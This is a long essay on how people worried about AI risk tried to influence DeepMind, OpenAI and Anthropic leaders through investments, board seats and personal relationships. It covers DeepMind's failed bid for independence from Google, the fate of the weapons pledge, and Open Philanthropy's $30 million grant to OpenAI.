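# Influencing AI laboratory leaders through personal relationships: what it achieved at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

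## Why people concerned about AI risk sought the trust of laboratory leaders

From about 2010 to 2021, many people who worried about advanced artificial intelligence tried to make it safer by earning the trust of the executives who seemed likely to build it. Some invested in the executives' organisations or gave them grants. Others joined their boards, or were the executives' advisers, employees or friends. These organisations, called laboratories or labs, are the companies and nonprofits that build the most capable AI systems. The leading ones were aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For most of the period the two that mattered were DeepMind and OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

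People concerned about AI risk sought the trust of laboratory leaders because they thought an adviser whom a chief executive trusted might do more good than a law. Only a few organisations looked capable of building AGI, so a few leaders would probably decide how much to spend on safety, when to release a system and whether to slow down with a rival close behind. Those leaders said that they took the danger seriously. Governments mostly paid it little attention, and many people who worried about AI thought that an early law would be a bad one.

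### The organisations and the people around them

DeepMind began as an independent London company. Google bought it in 2014 and from then on had the final legal say over it. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a capped-profit arm, which could take outside investment but limited investors' returns and answered to the nonprofit's board. These legal structures determine who can overrule a laboratory's leader, even one sympathetic to concerns about AI risk.

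Much of the early thinking about AI risk came from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked on *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines far more capable than people. The institute also housed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose researchers studied the politics of AI. Much of the funding came from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Many of the staff and donors were part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

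The people concerned about AI risk were a small group, at first somewhat separate from the people building AI. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority for the organisation that year. He wrote that most of the organisations working on the risks had ties to effective altruism, and that few of their people had much experience of mainstream machine learning. Someone therefore had to build relationships with AI researchers. Over a couple of months, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 researchers outside their circle for a conversation and got 25, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs.

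Most of those who talked to Karnofsky had not spent much time on the question but seemed broadly supportive. He had looked specifically for critics and met fewer than he expected, though a few prominent researchers he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to speak. Sympathetic people are easier to get a meeting with, so a funder who judges a field by the people who agree to meet will probably think it friendlier than it is.

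### Why companies and not governments

In his post, Karnofsky also explained why he didn't favour starting with legislation. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it might slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. Loud campaigning could also backfire, because researchers who feared regulation might turn against anyone who raised the risks. In his view, one of the best safeguards against doing harm by accident was to be as well connected as possible, both to leading AI researchers and to the people who had thought longest about the dangers. This is a more modest case for relationships than the bet on executives, since Karnofsky wanted connections partly so that his own organisation would make fewer mistakes.

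Two years later Jade Leung, who worked at GovAI, went further in a talk to an effective altruism conference, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung 2019). She argued that states were ill-equipped to lead while rules for AI were still forming. Legislation treats a technology as fixed, she said, but AI would keep changing. Governments lacked the in-house expertise to judge where it was heading, so they would either clamp down out of fear or do too little too late. In her view, private labs saw the technology first and already operated across borders.

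She argued that companies could be trusted to use this position well because doing so was in their own interest. Firms that ignore governance end up with costly rules written by others, and they lose customers and employees when they offend public opinion. Her example was DNA synthesis companies, which voluntarily began screening orders for malicious uses. A couple of years later, screening became US policy.

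Leung qualified these claims heavily. She said that companies can't pass laws and that outside bodies are often better at checking whether anyone keeps a promise. In the questions afterwards, she added that some companies don't care about safety and ethics and can get away with it. She also recalled having been sceptical about how much technical researchers inside companies affect company strategy. That doubt is in some tension with the common advice at the time that people worried about AI risk should go and work at these companies.

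The premise about governments did not hold for long either. A commenter on Leung's talk objected that she had argued against a caricature of regulation, which can in fact set broad outcomes, leave the detail to experts and make named senior managers legally responsible. Two or three years after the talk, another commenter asked whether GovAI still agreed with it. A colleague of Leung's there replied that AI policy was now far more prominent and that the European Commission had proposed comprehensive legislation. He said both counted against the claims that states were ill-equipped and that labs were better placed. He still thought companies had some incentive to act in the public interest, but he wasn't sure it outweighed their other incentives.

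### Dafoe's model: research as preparation for someone else's decision

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford who later took a post at DeepMind, gave researchers a theory that connected knowing a chief executive with knowing what to tell him. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) described what he called a two-stage asset-decision model, in which research first produces assets, and those assets later help somebody make an important decision well. The decision-makers could be AI researchers, activists, public intellectuals, chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state.

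"Assets" here include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also a shared perception of the risks, competent and well-motivated advisers, and those advisers' credibility, authority and connections. Dafoe contrasted this with a "product model", in which research is funded to get written answers to specific questions. The product model suits a vaccine programme. For AI governance, he thought it missed most of the value, because perhaps 80% came from things other than the written product: experts brought in from other fields, researchers who grew more competent by doing the work, prestige for people with thoughtful views on long-term risk, and a larger pool of trained juniors with places to go. For technical safety research, he thought the written product was worth more, though still less than half of the total. These figures are one experienced person's estimates, and he offered no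 data to support them.

He valued people above papers because plans go out of date. He argued that anyone who tried to write a blueprint for the international control of AI many years ahead would almost certainly fail, because too much would depend on circumstances nobody could foresee. But he thought the attempt would leave that person better prepared to write a usable plan when one was needed.

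Dafoe illustrated this with the effort of 1945 and 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others foresee the problem. But the outcome depended on bargaining between Washington and Moscow, espionage, technical detail and the habits of a few individuals. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical brilliance of people such as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, nearly scuttled it. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that experts need broad preparation, the ability to adapt, and trusted access to those with power "in the room".

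Dafoe was referring to a diplomatic setting, but the phrase also fits the plan of people who wanted to advise laboratories, and they could easily read it that way. His example also shows how little access can achieve by itself, since Bush and Oppenheimer had plenty of it and their ideas still failed later, when other people were handling them.

Dafoe described several ways advanced AI might go wrong, and the case for courting laboratory leaders follows from only one of them. In what he called the superintelligence perspective, a single system might become vastly more capable than people, and fairly suddenly. It would then make sense to find the groups most likely to build it and help them to have the best culture, organisation and safety expertise. But AI might instead arrive as an ecology of systems and services, or as a general-purpose technology like electricity, changing labour markets,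 surveillance and the balance of military power. Much of the harm would then come from competition and from institutions that can't keep up, and it would be hard to find one person who could prevent it by changing their mind. Dafoe gave weight to all of these possibilities and wanted a broad portfolio of work, with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than everyone concentrating on the labs.

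### Advice to take the jobs

Career advisers applied the same reasoning. In 2017, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. Brundage told readers to aim for the most influential relevant position they could reach because, other things being equal, the more senior they were in a government or a major AI company, the better their chance of setting policy as the technology matured. He recommended Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI as high priorities for readers who wanted to put ideas into practice.

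By about December 2021 the organisation's career review, *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, listed work at labs such as DeepMind or OpenAI first among its top jobs, especially on policy teams or in "other influential roles", followed by think tanks, Congress, federal agencies and universities. At the two labs, it was confident in recommending only certain jobs in safety, policy, security and, at DeepMind, ethics. It also estimated that there were perhaps 20 to 50 full-time technical safety researchers and only a handful of people working on long-term strategy and policy. In a field that small, one friend of a chief executive could seem to hold a large share of the available influence.

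In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021), who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, suggested that people prepare for an "AI crunch time", a period of between one and twenty years in which the most consequential decisions might be made. They could spend the years beforehand earning credibility through dedicated service, so as to be in position when it came. He guessed that many of the decisions would be made by security and technology policymakers in the United States, China and a few other places, and by leading technology firms with very large computing resources.

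His examples of such firms were Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Google owned DeepMind, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019. An adviser who had won over the head of either laboratory might therefore still have no direct influence on the people who paid for its computers.

People concerned about AI risk also disagreed about what to ask laboratory leaders to do. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and he reported very little agreement on which ones were even beneficial on balance. They did not agree on whether faster AI progress made a catastrophe more or less likely. Building trust first and deciding what to ask for later is a defensible way to act under that much uncertainty, but it meant that for years some people sought leaders' trust without a settled view of what those leaders ought to do.

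### Influence without the power to compel

All this gives an adviser relational influence. This is influence over a decision that comes from being trusted or liked by the person who makes it, with no power to compel them. A former colleague whose calls the chief executive always takes has this kind of influence. Formal power is a right to decide, block or dismiss that rests on law, contract or a company's rules. Regulators who can refuse a licence have it, as do directors with a vote and investors with a contractual veto.

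When a leader says no, a trusted friend can argue again, resign in protest or go to the newspapers, but cannot stop the decision as someone with a veto can. Many people have had both personal trust and some formal power, which makes the cases harder to interpret. A donor who receives a board seat has a vote, but may also hope that friendly conversation will make using it unnecessary. An employee has little formal power but can leave, and if enough employees threaten to leave together, a chief executive has to listen.

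### Four links between advice and outcome

Dafoe's model includes little detail about how an asset leads to a good decision. When the asset is a trusted adviser and a laboratory's leader makes the decision, at least four things have to go right for that to happen.

For a personal relationship to change what a laboratory does, the adviser needs access to the leader and has to persuade them. The leader also needs the authority to act. The head of a subsidiary may need the parent company's consent, and a chief executive may need the support of a board, investors or key staff. Finally, the decision has to last under financial and competitive pressure. A promise to hold back a dangerous system is easy to keep when no such system exists and much harder once a rival is about to release one.

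Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their separate chances. In an invented example, an adviser has an 80% chance of being heard and, if heard, a 60% chance of persuading the leader. If persuaded, the leader has a 60% chance of being able to act, and the resulting decision has a 30% chance of surviving. The chance that all four steps succeed is about 9%, even though each of the first three is more likely than not to succeed.

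| Invented case | Access | Persuasion | Authority | Persistence | Chance that all four hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | about 9% |
| Better access | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | about 10% |
| Perfect access | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | about 11% |
| Better persistence | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | about 17% |

Raising access from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about one percentage point, and even guaranteed access adds only about two. Doubling persistence doubles the result. Strengthening the weakest link helps most because it has the most room to improve. This calculation ignores how hard each link is to strengthen, and persistence may well be the hardest. Still, time spent with a leader mostly improves access and persuasion. Formal power does more for persistence, since a contract or a board's veto can still bind a leader who has changed his mind.

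Multiplying four numbers oversimplifies real cases, because one link can be weak when another is strong. A leader whom one adviser persuades easily may be just as easy for the next visitor to persuade, in which case persistence is low exactly where persuasion is high. Some leaders would have made the safer choice anyway, and the adviser deserves credit only for the difference. If the invented leader above had a 5% chance of making and keeping the same decision unprompted, the adviser would have added less than four percentage points. The calculation also ignores the possibility that a failed attempt does harm. Brundage warned in 2017 that someone who promotes the idea that machine intelligence confers an advantage over rivals, and says too little about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely.

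## DeepMind and Google: friendly investors, a safety board and a failed separation

DeepMind was the first laboratory where people worried about AI risk tried to gain influence through personal ties. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and some of its early investors bought shares partly to monitor it. The founders already took the dangers seriously. After selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, they spent years seeking legal protection against their parent company.

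The fullest account of those years is *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis and DeepMind. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to tianpan.co's review, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). The interviews make the book detailed, but it draws heavily on the side that lost the argument with Google.

### Investors who wanted a voice

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, became interested in AI risk through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The two met in 2009. In a 2023 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution*, Tallinn recalled looking for flaws in Yudkowsky's arguments and finding none. He gave Yudkowsky's organisation some money, then began presenting the arguments himself to people who might listen more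 readily to a successful businessman. He thought his reputation might also get him into companies that were building potentially dangerous technology. He approached Hassabis at a conference, and became an investor in DeepMind, eventually a board member, and a friend of Hassabis.

Tallinn told the interviewer that he invested in companies doing fundamental AI research to have some influence over what happened inside them, not to make money. He also worried that his money would speed them up, so he tried to buy "just enough to have a voice". By his account, his fund skipped DeepMind's first round of investment, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. A shareholder with 1% almost never decides a vote, so whatever influence Tallinn had came from his board seat and from Hassabis's liking for him.

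Tallinn told founders that he was investing his own money and had no boss, so he could take their side if they felt uneasy about a profitable deal. A venture capital fund, by contrast, has to answer to its own investors. He gave the example of a defence contract, which he wouldn't push founders to accept. This support helps founders only while they and their investors control the company. Once Google owned DeepMind, Tallinn could offer Hassabis friendship and advice, and he said in 2023 that he still saw him on about every second trip to London.

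By then he had become gloomy about the approach. He had aimed to "displace money that doesn't care", he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), but "Plan A failed". He complained that people at the laboratories were worried in private but avoided any public step that would deal with the problem. He was particularly disappointed that laboratories he had funded, including Anthropic, had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. His verdict covers a portfolio of more than 100 startups, so it doesn't show how much he achieved at DeepMind. There is also some reason to doubt that his money displaced anyone else's there, because Mallaby describes a company increasingly short of funds before 2014, and a careful investor's money probably adds to the total in such a company.

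The other two famous early investors had different motives. Mallaby writes that the venture capitalist Peter Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in AGI. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Elon Musk told Vanity Fair that he bought shares to stay informed about the progress of AI, according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). Mallaby writes that Musk boasted about his stake to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company, an outcome Musk didn't want.

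### What the founders asked for when they sold

Hassabis wasn't keen to join Google, according to Mallaby, but he disliked spending his time raising money. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who he felt didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried and failed to buy DeepMind. Google won mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. It paid £400 million (Fortune, 2019), or about $650 million at the time.

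The founders are said to have agreed to the sale on two conditions: Google would set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of DeepMind's work, and nobody would use DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders cannot check the wording or what was supposed to happen if Google broke it. A timeline by Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, lists the ethics board as "reportedly" a condition of the sale. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 blog post, reproduces that timeline and also describes the ban on military use as a condition, but its writer was not a party to the deal.

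The evidence that the board existed is better, because Suleyman, one of the founders, talked about it to Wired UK. He said it dealt with ethical questions about AGI, which he expected to be another 10 to 30 years away. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported his remarks and noted that this board was still secret, even after DeepMind had announced a second, public group. A secret board is a weak check on a large company, because outsiders wouldn't know if Google ignored it.

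The founders also lost bargaining power when they signed, because they could no longer turn Google down and go to another buyer. They were now employees with a promise from Google, and they depended on Google for computers and salaries.

### August 2015: the meeting at SpaceX

The safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, came as outside guests to hear DeepMind's founders and Google's leaders discuss how they would handle the technology. Kirsch's timeline records one informal meeting that year, after which the company "effectively abandoned" the arrangement.

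The people at the meeting were unlikely to settle anything. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind the year before and was still bitter that the founders had refused. He and Page had also quarrelled about whether to worry that AI might replace humanity. Page called the worry "speciesist", which appalled Musk. An overseer who thinks the owner is indifferent to human survival will probably want the power to stop him, and there is no sign that this board had that power.

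Four months later Musk helped launch OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he had invited both men in good faith and they had used what they heard of DeepMind's plans to double-cross him. Hassabis had hoped to bring the best AI researchers together in a single careful team, something like the Manhattan Project, and in his view a second well-funded laboratory made that impossible.

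The charge that Musk took the idea from the meeting is probably too strong. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with him, had already emailed Musk in May 2015 to suggest that someone other than Google should build AGI first, according to messages that came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. So Musk had a rival project in mind before he hosted the meeting. He may still have learned things there that made the project seem more urgent, and he evidently didn't tell his guests about it. He also wanted control for himself, as his 2017 fight for control of OpenAI showed. The episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes to influence a laboratory by involving worried and powerful people. DeepMind gave two such people confidential access, got no oversight in return, and within months was competing with an organisation they had funded.

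### Project Mario

The founders then tried to change who controlled DeepMind, in an effort called Project Mario that Mallaby dates from 2015 to 2019. It began as Google was reorganising under a new holding company, Alphabet. Page became Alphabet's chief executive, and Sundar Pichai took over Google, which earned nearly all the money.

The first proposal was a "3-3-3" board, with three directors from DeepMind, three from its parent company and three independent outsiders. Five votes would make a majority, so either DeepMind's directors or the parent's could outvote the other side by winning over two of the outsiders. Google would have given up its final say, and the choice of outsiders would have mattered a great deal. The proposed board also differed greatly from the 2014 safety board, because a company's directors can normally dismiss its chief executive and approve its major decisions.

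Page supported the idea and Pichai refused. Pichai had a reasonable business case. Google was paying for DeepMind's large losses, and he had called AI the key to the company's future, as Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) noted. DeepMind was asking him to fund the research while other people decided what Google could do with it, and few chief executives would agree to that. Mallaby describes considerable tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017, with Pichai focused on the nearer term. However, most of the evidence for Page's and Pichai's positions comes from DeepMind's side, which can make Pichai seem merely short-sighted.

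DeepMind's founders later proposed a more ambitious structure, a "global interest company", which would serve the world at large rather than its shareholders. The Wall Street Journal confirmed part of this in 2021, well before Mallaby's book appeared. Citing people familiar with the plans, it reported that the founders had sought a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces the opening of that story.

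Hassabis and Suleyman also tried to make DeepMind independent again. Mallaby says in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that they persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the separation, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree to it. Hassabis had accused Hoffman of double-crossing him in 2015.

By 2018 the two sides had a term sheet, a document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract. It provided DeepMind with $15 billion over ten years. At that rate, $1.5 billion a year, Hoffman's pledge would have covered about eight months. The founders could use his pledge to show Google they were serious, but it could not replace Google's money. They also could not separate without Google's consent, because Google owned DeepMind.

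By one account, the deal collapsed in 2019. Suleyman, who had pushed Google harder than the other founders for an ethics and safety board, went on leave that August. A DeepMind spokeswoman told Fortune that he was taking time out "after 10 hectic years" and did not explain why the company had put him on leave. The Wall Street Journal, however, reported that Google called off the talks in April 2021, when Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort to negotiate a more autonomous structure was over. Perhaps the serious bargaining ended in 2019 and some discussion carried on, but the two accounts don't settle this.

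On that call Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's AI research and its uses. DeepMind had some representation, as Suleyman had sat on Google's oversight board and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was due to join it. But the founders had wanted a board that could outvote Google.

### Why the support at the top was not enough

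Project Mario went well for as long as it depended on personal relationships. DeepMind's founders could talk to Larry Page, the head of Alphabet, whenever they needed to, and they persuaded him. On paper, Page also had the authority to impose the plan, but he didn't use it against Sundar Pichai, who ran Google. According to Mallaby, Google's founders understood AI's potential better than Pichai did but were no longer active enough in the company to outweigh him. In December 2019 Page stepped down and Pichai became head of Alphabet as well.

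This kind of failure is hard to see from outside. Page had handed the daily running of Google to Pichai, who did not inherit his goodwill toward DeepMind. But to an adviser in 2016, Page would still have looked like the ideal person to win over, because he had co-founded the company, sat at the top of it and supported DeepMind. If Page had signed a binding agreement in 2015, Pichai would have inherited the obligation.

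DeepMind found it easier to set up outside oversight where Google had less to lose. In February 2016, as it moved into healthcare, it appointed nine independent experts to review its work with Britain's National Health Service. A participant in that work, writing in the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies*, described the panel as an ambitious attempt to do more than the law required. The health project still attracted heavy criticism, but the panel suggests that DeepMind's leaders were sincere about independent scrutiny, and that Google's refusal was a bigger obstacle than any lack of interest from them.

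In 2019, the same year that Project Mario failed, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise on its AI work, with four meetings planned that year. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that Google cancelled the council after little more than a week, amid a dispute over some of its members. Google had created the council voluntarily and was free to end it.

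### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis concluded from the failure that he had been wrong to seek such safeguards at all. He called the talks with Google a "trustless negotiation", meaning an attempt to design rules that would hold even if neither side trusted the other, and said he would put the energy into "creating real trust". He has also said that "safety isn't about governance structures". Kirsch quotes both remarks to criticise them, but there is a serious argument behind them.

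Writing rules that work without trust requires each side to imagine the other behaving badly. For years DeepMind's lawyers were in effect asking Google to prepare for the possibility that it would betray humanity. Google's executives were unlikely to enjoy this, and Hassabis would need their cooperation if something dangerous happened. Rules also have to anticipate the situation they will govern, which is difficult for a charter written in 2018 for the arrival of AGI. Dafoe saw the same problem in early blueprints for international control. A person the chief executive trusts can instead respond to events as they happen.

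A position inside Google may also allow wider influence than independence would have. An independent DeepMind would have governed itself but had no say over Google, which had its own large AI research group, Google Brain, and enormous computing power. Google would presumably have carried on developing AI without DeepMind, whereas an insider could hope to make the whole company more careful.

Later events strengthen this argument where money is concerned. Axios reported that OpenAI was projecting losses of $14 billion for 2026 alone. The 2018 term sheet would have given DeepMind only slightly more than that over a decade. With an excellent charter but only $1.5 billion a year, DeepMind might have dropped out of the leading group, and its safeguards would then have covered a laboratory that no longer mattered much. It could have raised more from other investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic later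 did, but those investors would have had their own demands.

The weak point is that Hassabis's influence over Pichai would rest only on their relationship, and Pichai could hear him out and go ahead anyway. Hassabis had also just lost the negotiation and wanted to stay, so his conclusion was convenient for him. Mallaby told Axios that people make a harsher criticism, saying Hassabis is so consumed with being the one who brings AI to the world that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby added that this is typical of successful founders.

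### What the seat achieved after ChatGPT

For several years the arrangement seemed to work. Insiders told reporters that Hassabis resisted some efforts that might have brought Alphabet new revenue, and that he kept DeepMind working on science. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system. Google funded this work but got little product from it, and would probably have given a less trusted manager less freedom.

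After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red". In April 2023 it combined DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind. The merger is the best evidence for his approach. Four years after failing to win independence for DeepMind, he was running nearly all of Google's most advanced AI research, far more than the 3-3-3 board would have governed.

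But Google gave Hassabis this authority to go faster. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that the company wanted to "significantly accelerate" its progress and stop falling behind. Hassabis accepted the job on those terms. About five months after ChatGPT's release, he told Mallaby that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Because the job's main purpose was to help Google catch up, he could hardly use it to slow the company down much. He had also passed up an earlier chance to reduce competition. Around 2019, according to four people familiar with the episode, he turned down OpenAI's offer of a joint venture on advanced AI.

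Safety work did gain a place in the larger organisation. Dafoe had joined DeepMind around 2021 and came to direct its work on frontier safety and governance, which made him the kind of prepared adviser he had called for in his own model. In May 2024 he co-wrote the announcement of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, for example by helping with a cyberattack. The company committed to testing its models often enough to notice when one was approaching such a level, and to having a plan ready.

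It is difficult to say how much of this is due to Dafoe or to Hassabis's standing. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published similar frameworks in 2023, and Google might well have followed them whoever it employed. Dafoe and his colleagues more plausibly affected the framework's quality than Google's decision to publish one. Google can also revise the framework, since it is the company's own policy. In August 2025 Fortune reported that British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its leading models at the time. The accusation concerned only a late report, but publishing a report on time is one of the easier things a safety-minded company can do.

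### The weapons pledge

Military work was the clearest test of trust because the founders had cared about it from the start. Over the years, Google and DeepMind's leaders made three separate promises about it, which people often confuse with one another.

| Promise | Who made it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported condition of the 2014 sale | Google, to DeepMind's founders | The wording remains private |
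| Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, 2018 | Hassabis, Google's Jeff Dean and DeepMind, among other signatories | No public withdrawal |
| Google's AI Principles, 2018 | Google, to the public | Google removed the language on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 |

Google adopted its 2018 AI principles after a staff revolt over a military contract, not because a trusted adviser had talked to the chief executive. The contract, Project Maven, was with the Pentagon and involved using AI to analyse drone footage. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts that roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google dropped the project and then adopted the principles. Hassabis may have supported them inside the company, but the staff revolt is enough to explain their adoption.

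When Google removed the weapons language in February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that accompanied the change. It is therefore hard to argue that Google simply overruled him, though outsiders don't know what he said in private or whether he had a real choice. In April 2026 Google agreed that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*), but he did not cancel the deal.

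Alex Turner, who worked on safety at DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent it. His attempt is an unusually well-described case of someone using personal access inside a laboratory. In February 2026 he wrote to Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had spoken out against government abuse of AI. Turner recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google's cloud business directly. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed a petition Turner organised, which asked Dean to fight for limits. Turner also asked Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over similar limits, and Dean signed it.

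Turner then wrote a 25-page alternative to the deal, which included contract language and proposed a body to review military uses. He hoped that Dean would agree to lead the body and threaten to leave if Google refused. Dean did not champion the plan, and Turner eventually sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never got back to him, Turner wrote in Transformer, and he resigned after learning from a group chat a few weeks later that Google had signed the deal.

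This account is Turner's alone, and he warns in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that readers can't verify how he characterises other people. The public outcome fits his story. Some very senior people listened to him, and Dean agreed to a request that required relatively little of him. Turner failed when he needed someone to risk a job or a relationship with Pichai. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. That is possible, but Dean never tried it. Dean left Google that August to found a startup, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon contract was the reason.

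Hassabis says that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that this is inconsistent with a blog post Hassabis co-wrote, which removed a prohibition. Hassabis might answer that his principles were always about responsible use and that the 2018 wording was only one way to express them. But if the principles can remain unchanged when their most specific commitment is removed, outsiders have very little to hold him to.

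Independence would have let Hassabis make the decision, but DeepMind would not necessarily have refused the Pentagon. Anthropic, which controls itself, declined to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI and xAI, also outside the big technology groups, signed deals much like Google's.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in Britain, told Bloomberg that Google responded to worried staff by encouraging them to trust the leadership. In May 2026 a group of London employees began the first formal campaign for a union at a leading AI laboratory, hoping to recover some of their bargaining power. Like DeepMind's founders in 2015, they wanted a right to be consulted that didn't depend on anyone's good opinion of them. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation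 service.

### August 2026

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the daily running of the laboratory but not the title of chief executive. He works from California and reports directly to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

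Hassabis doesn't seem to have lost a fight over safety. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out and that he preferred science to running a technology company. As chairman, he may still have influence with Pichai. But his strategy since 2019 had relied on his being personally present when decisions were made, and a successor does not automatically inherit the trust he built. The 3-3-3 board would have kept its seats whoever ran the laboratory. By then, Hassabis had published a proposal for a standards body within the US government that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories, the sort of governance structure he had given up trying to get from Google.

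## The OpenAI board seat that came with a $30 million grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and the funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the agreement (Open Philanthropy, 2017). This is the clearest documented case of people concerned about AI risk trying to influence a laboratory by getting close to its leaders. Open Philanthropy published its reasons at the time, along with the personal ties involved and the questions it planned to use to judge the result, whereas Jaan Tallinn explained his investment in DeepMind in interviews years later.

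### The terms and the reasoning

OpenAI was to receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, not restricted to safety research. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for all-staff and other meetings. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), careful study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. He and his colleagues also hoped to bring OpenAI closer to groups that studied the risks of AI, such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

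OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. A restricted grant would have paid for some safety research and little else. The partnership gave Karnofsky a vote on the direction of the whole organisation, but it also helped pay for OpenAI's main activity at the time, which was advancing the state of the art in AI.

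The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. One year's instalment would have covered about a fifth of the nonprofit's 2018 expenses, which were $51 million according to tax filings described in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Elon Musk, the best-known early donor, gave $38 million in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

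Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI was likely to do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It expected a few organisations in industry to be essential to reducing the risks from AI, because safety researchers would need somewhere to work alongside leading AI researchers, and those organisations could make safety research respectable and shape policy if powerful AI looked close. It wanted to be close to any organisation that was openly working toward transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did), was advancing the research, and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met these criteria.

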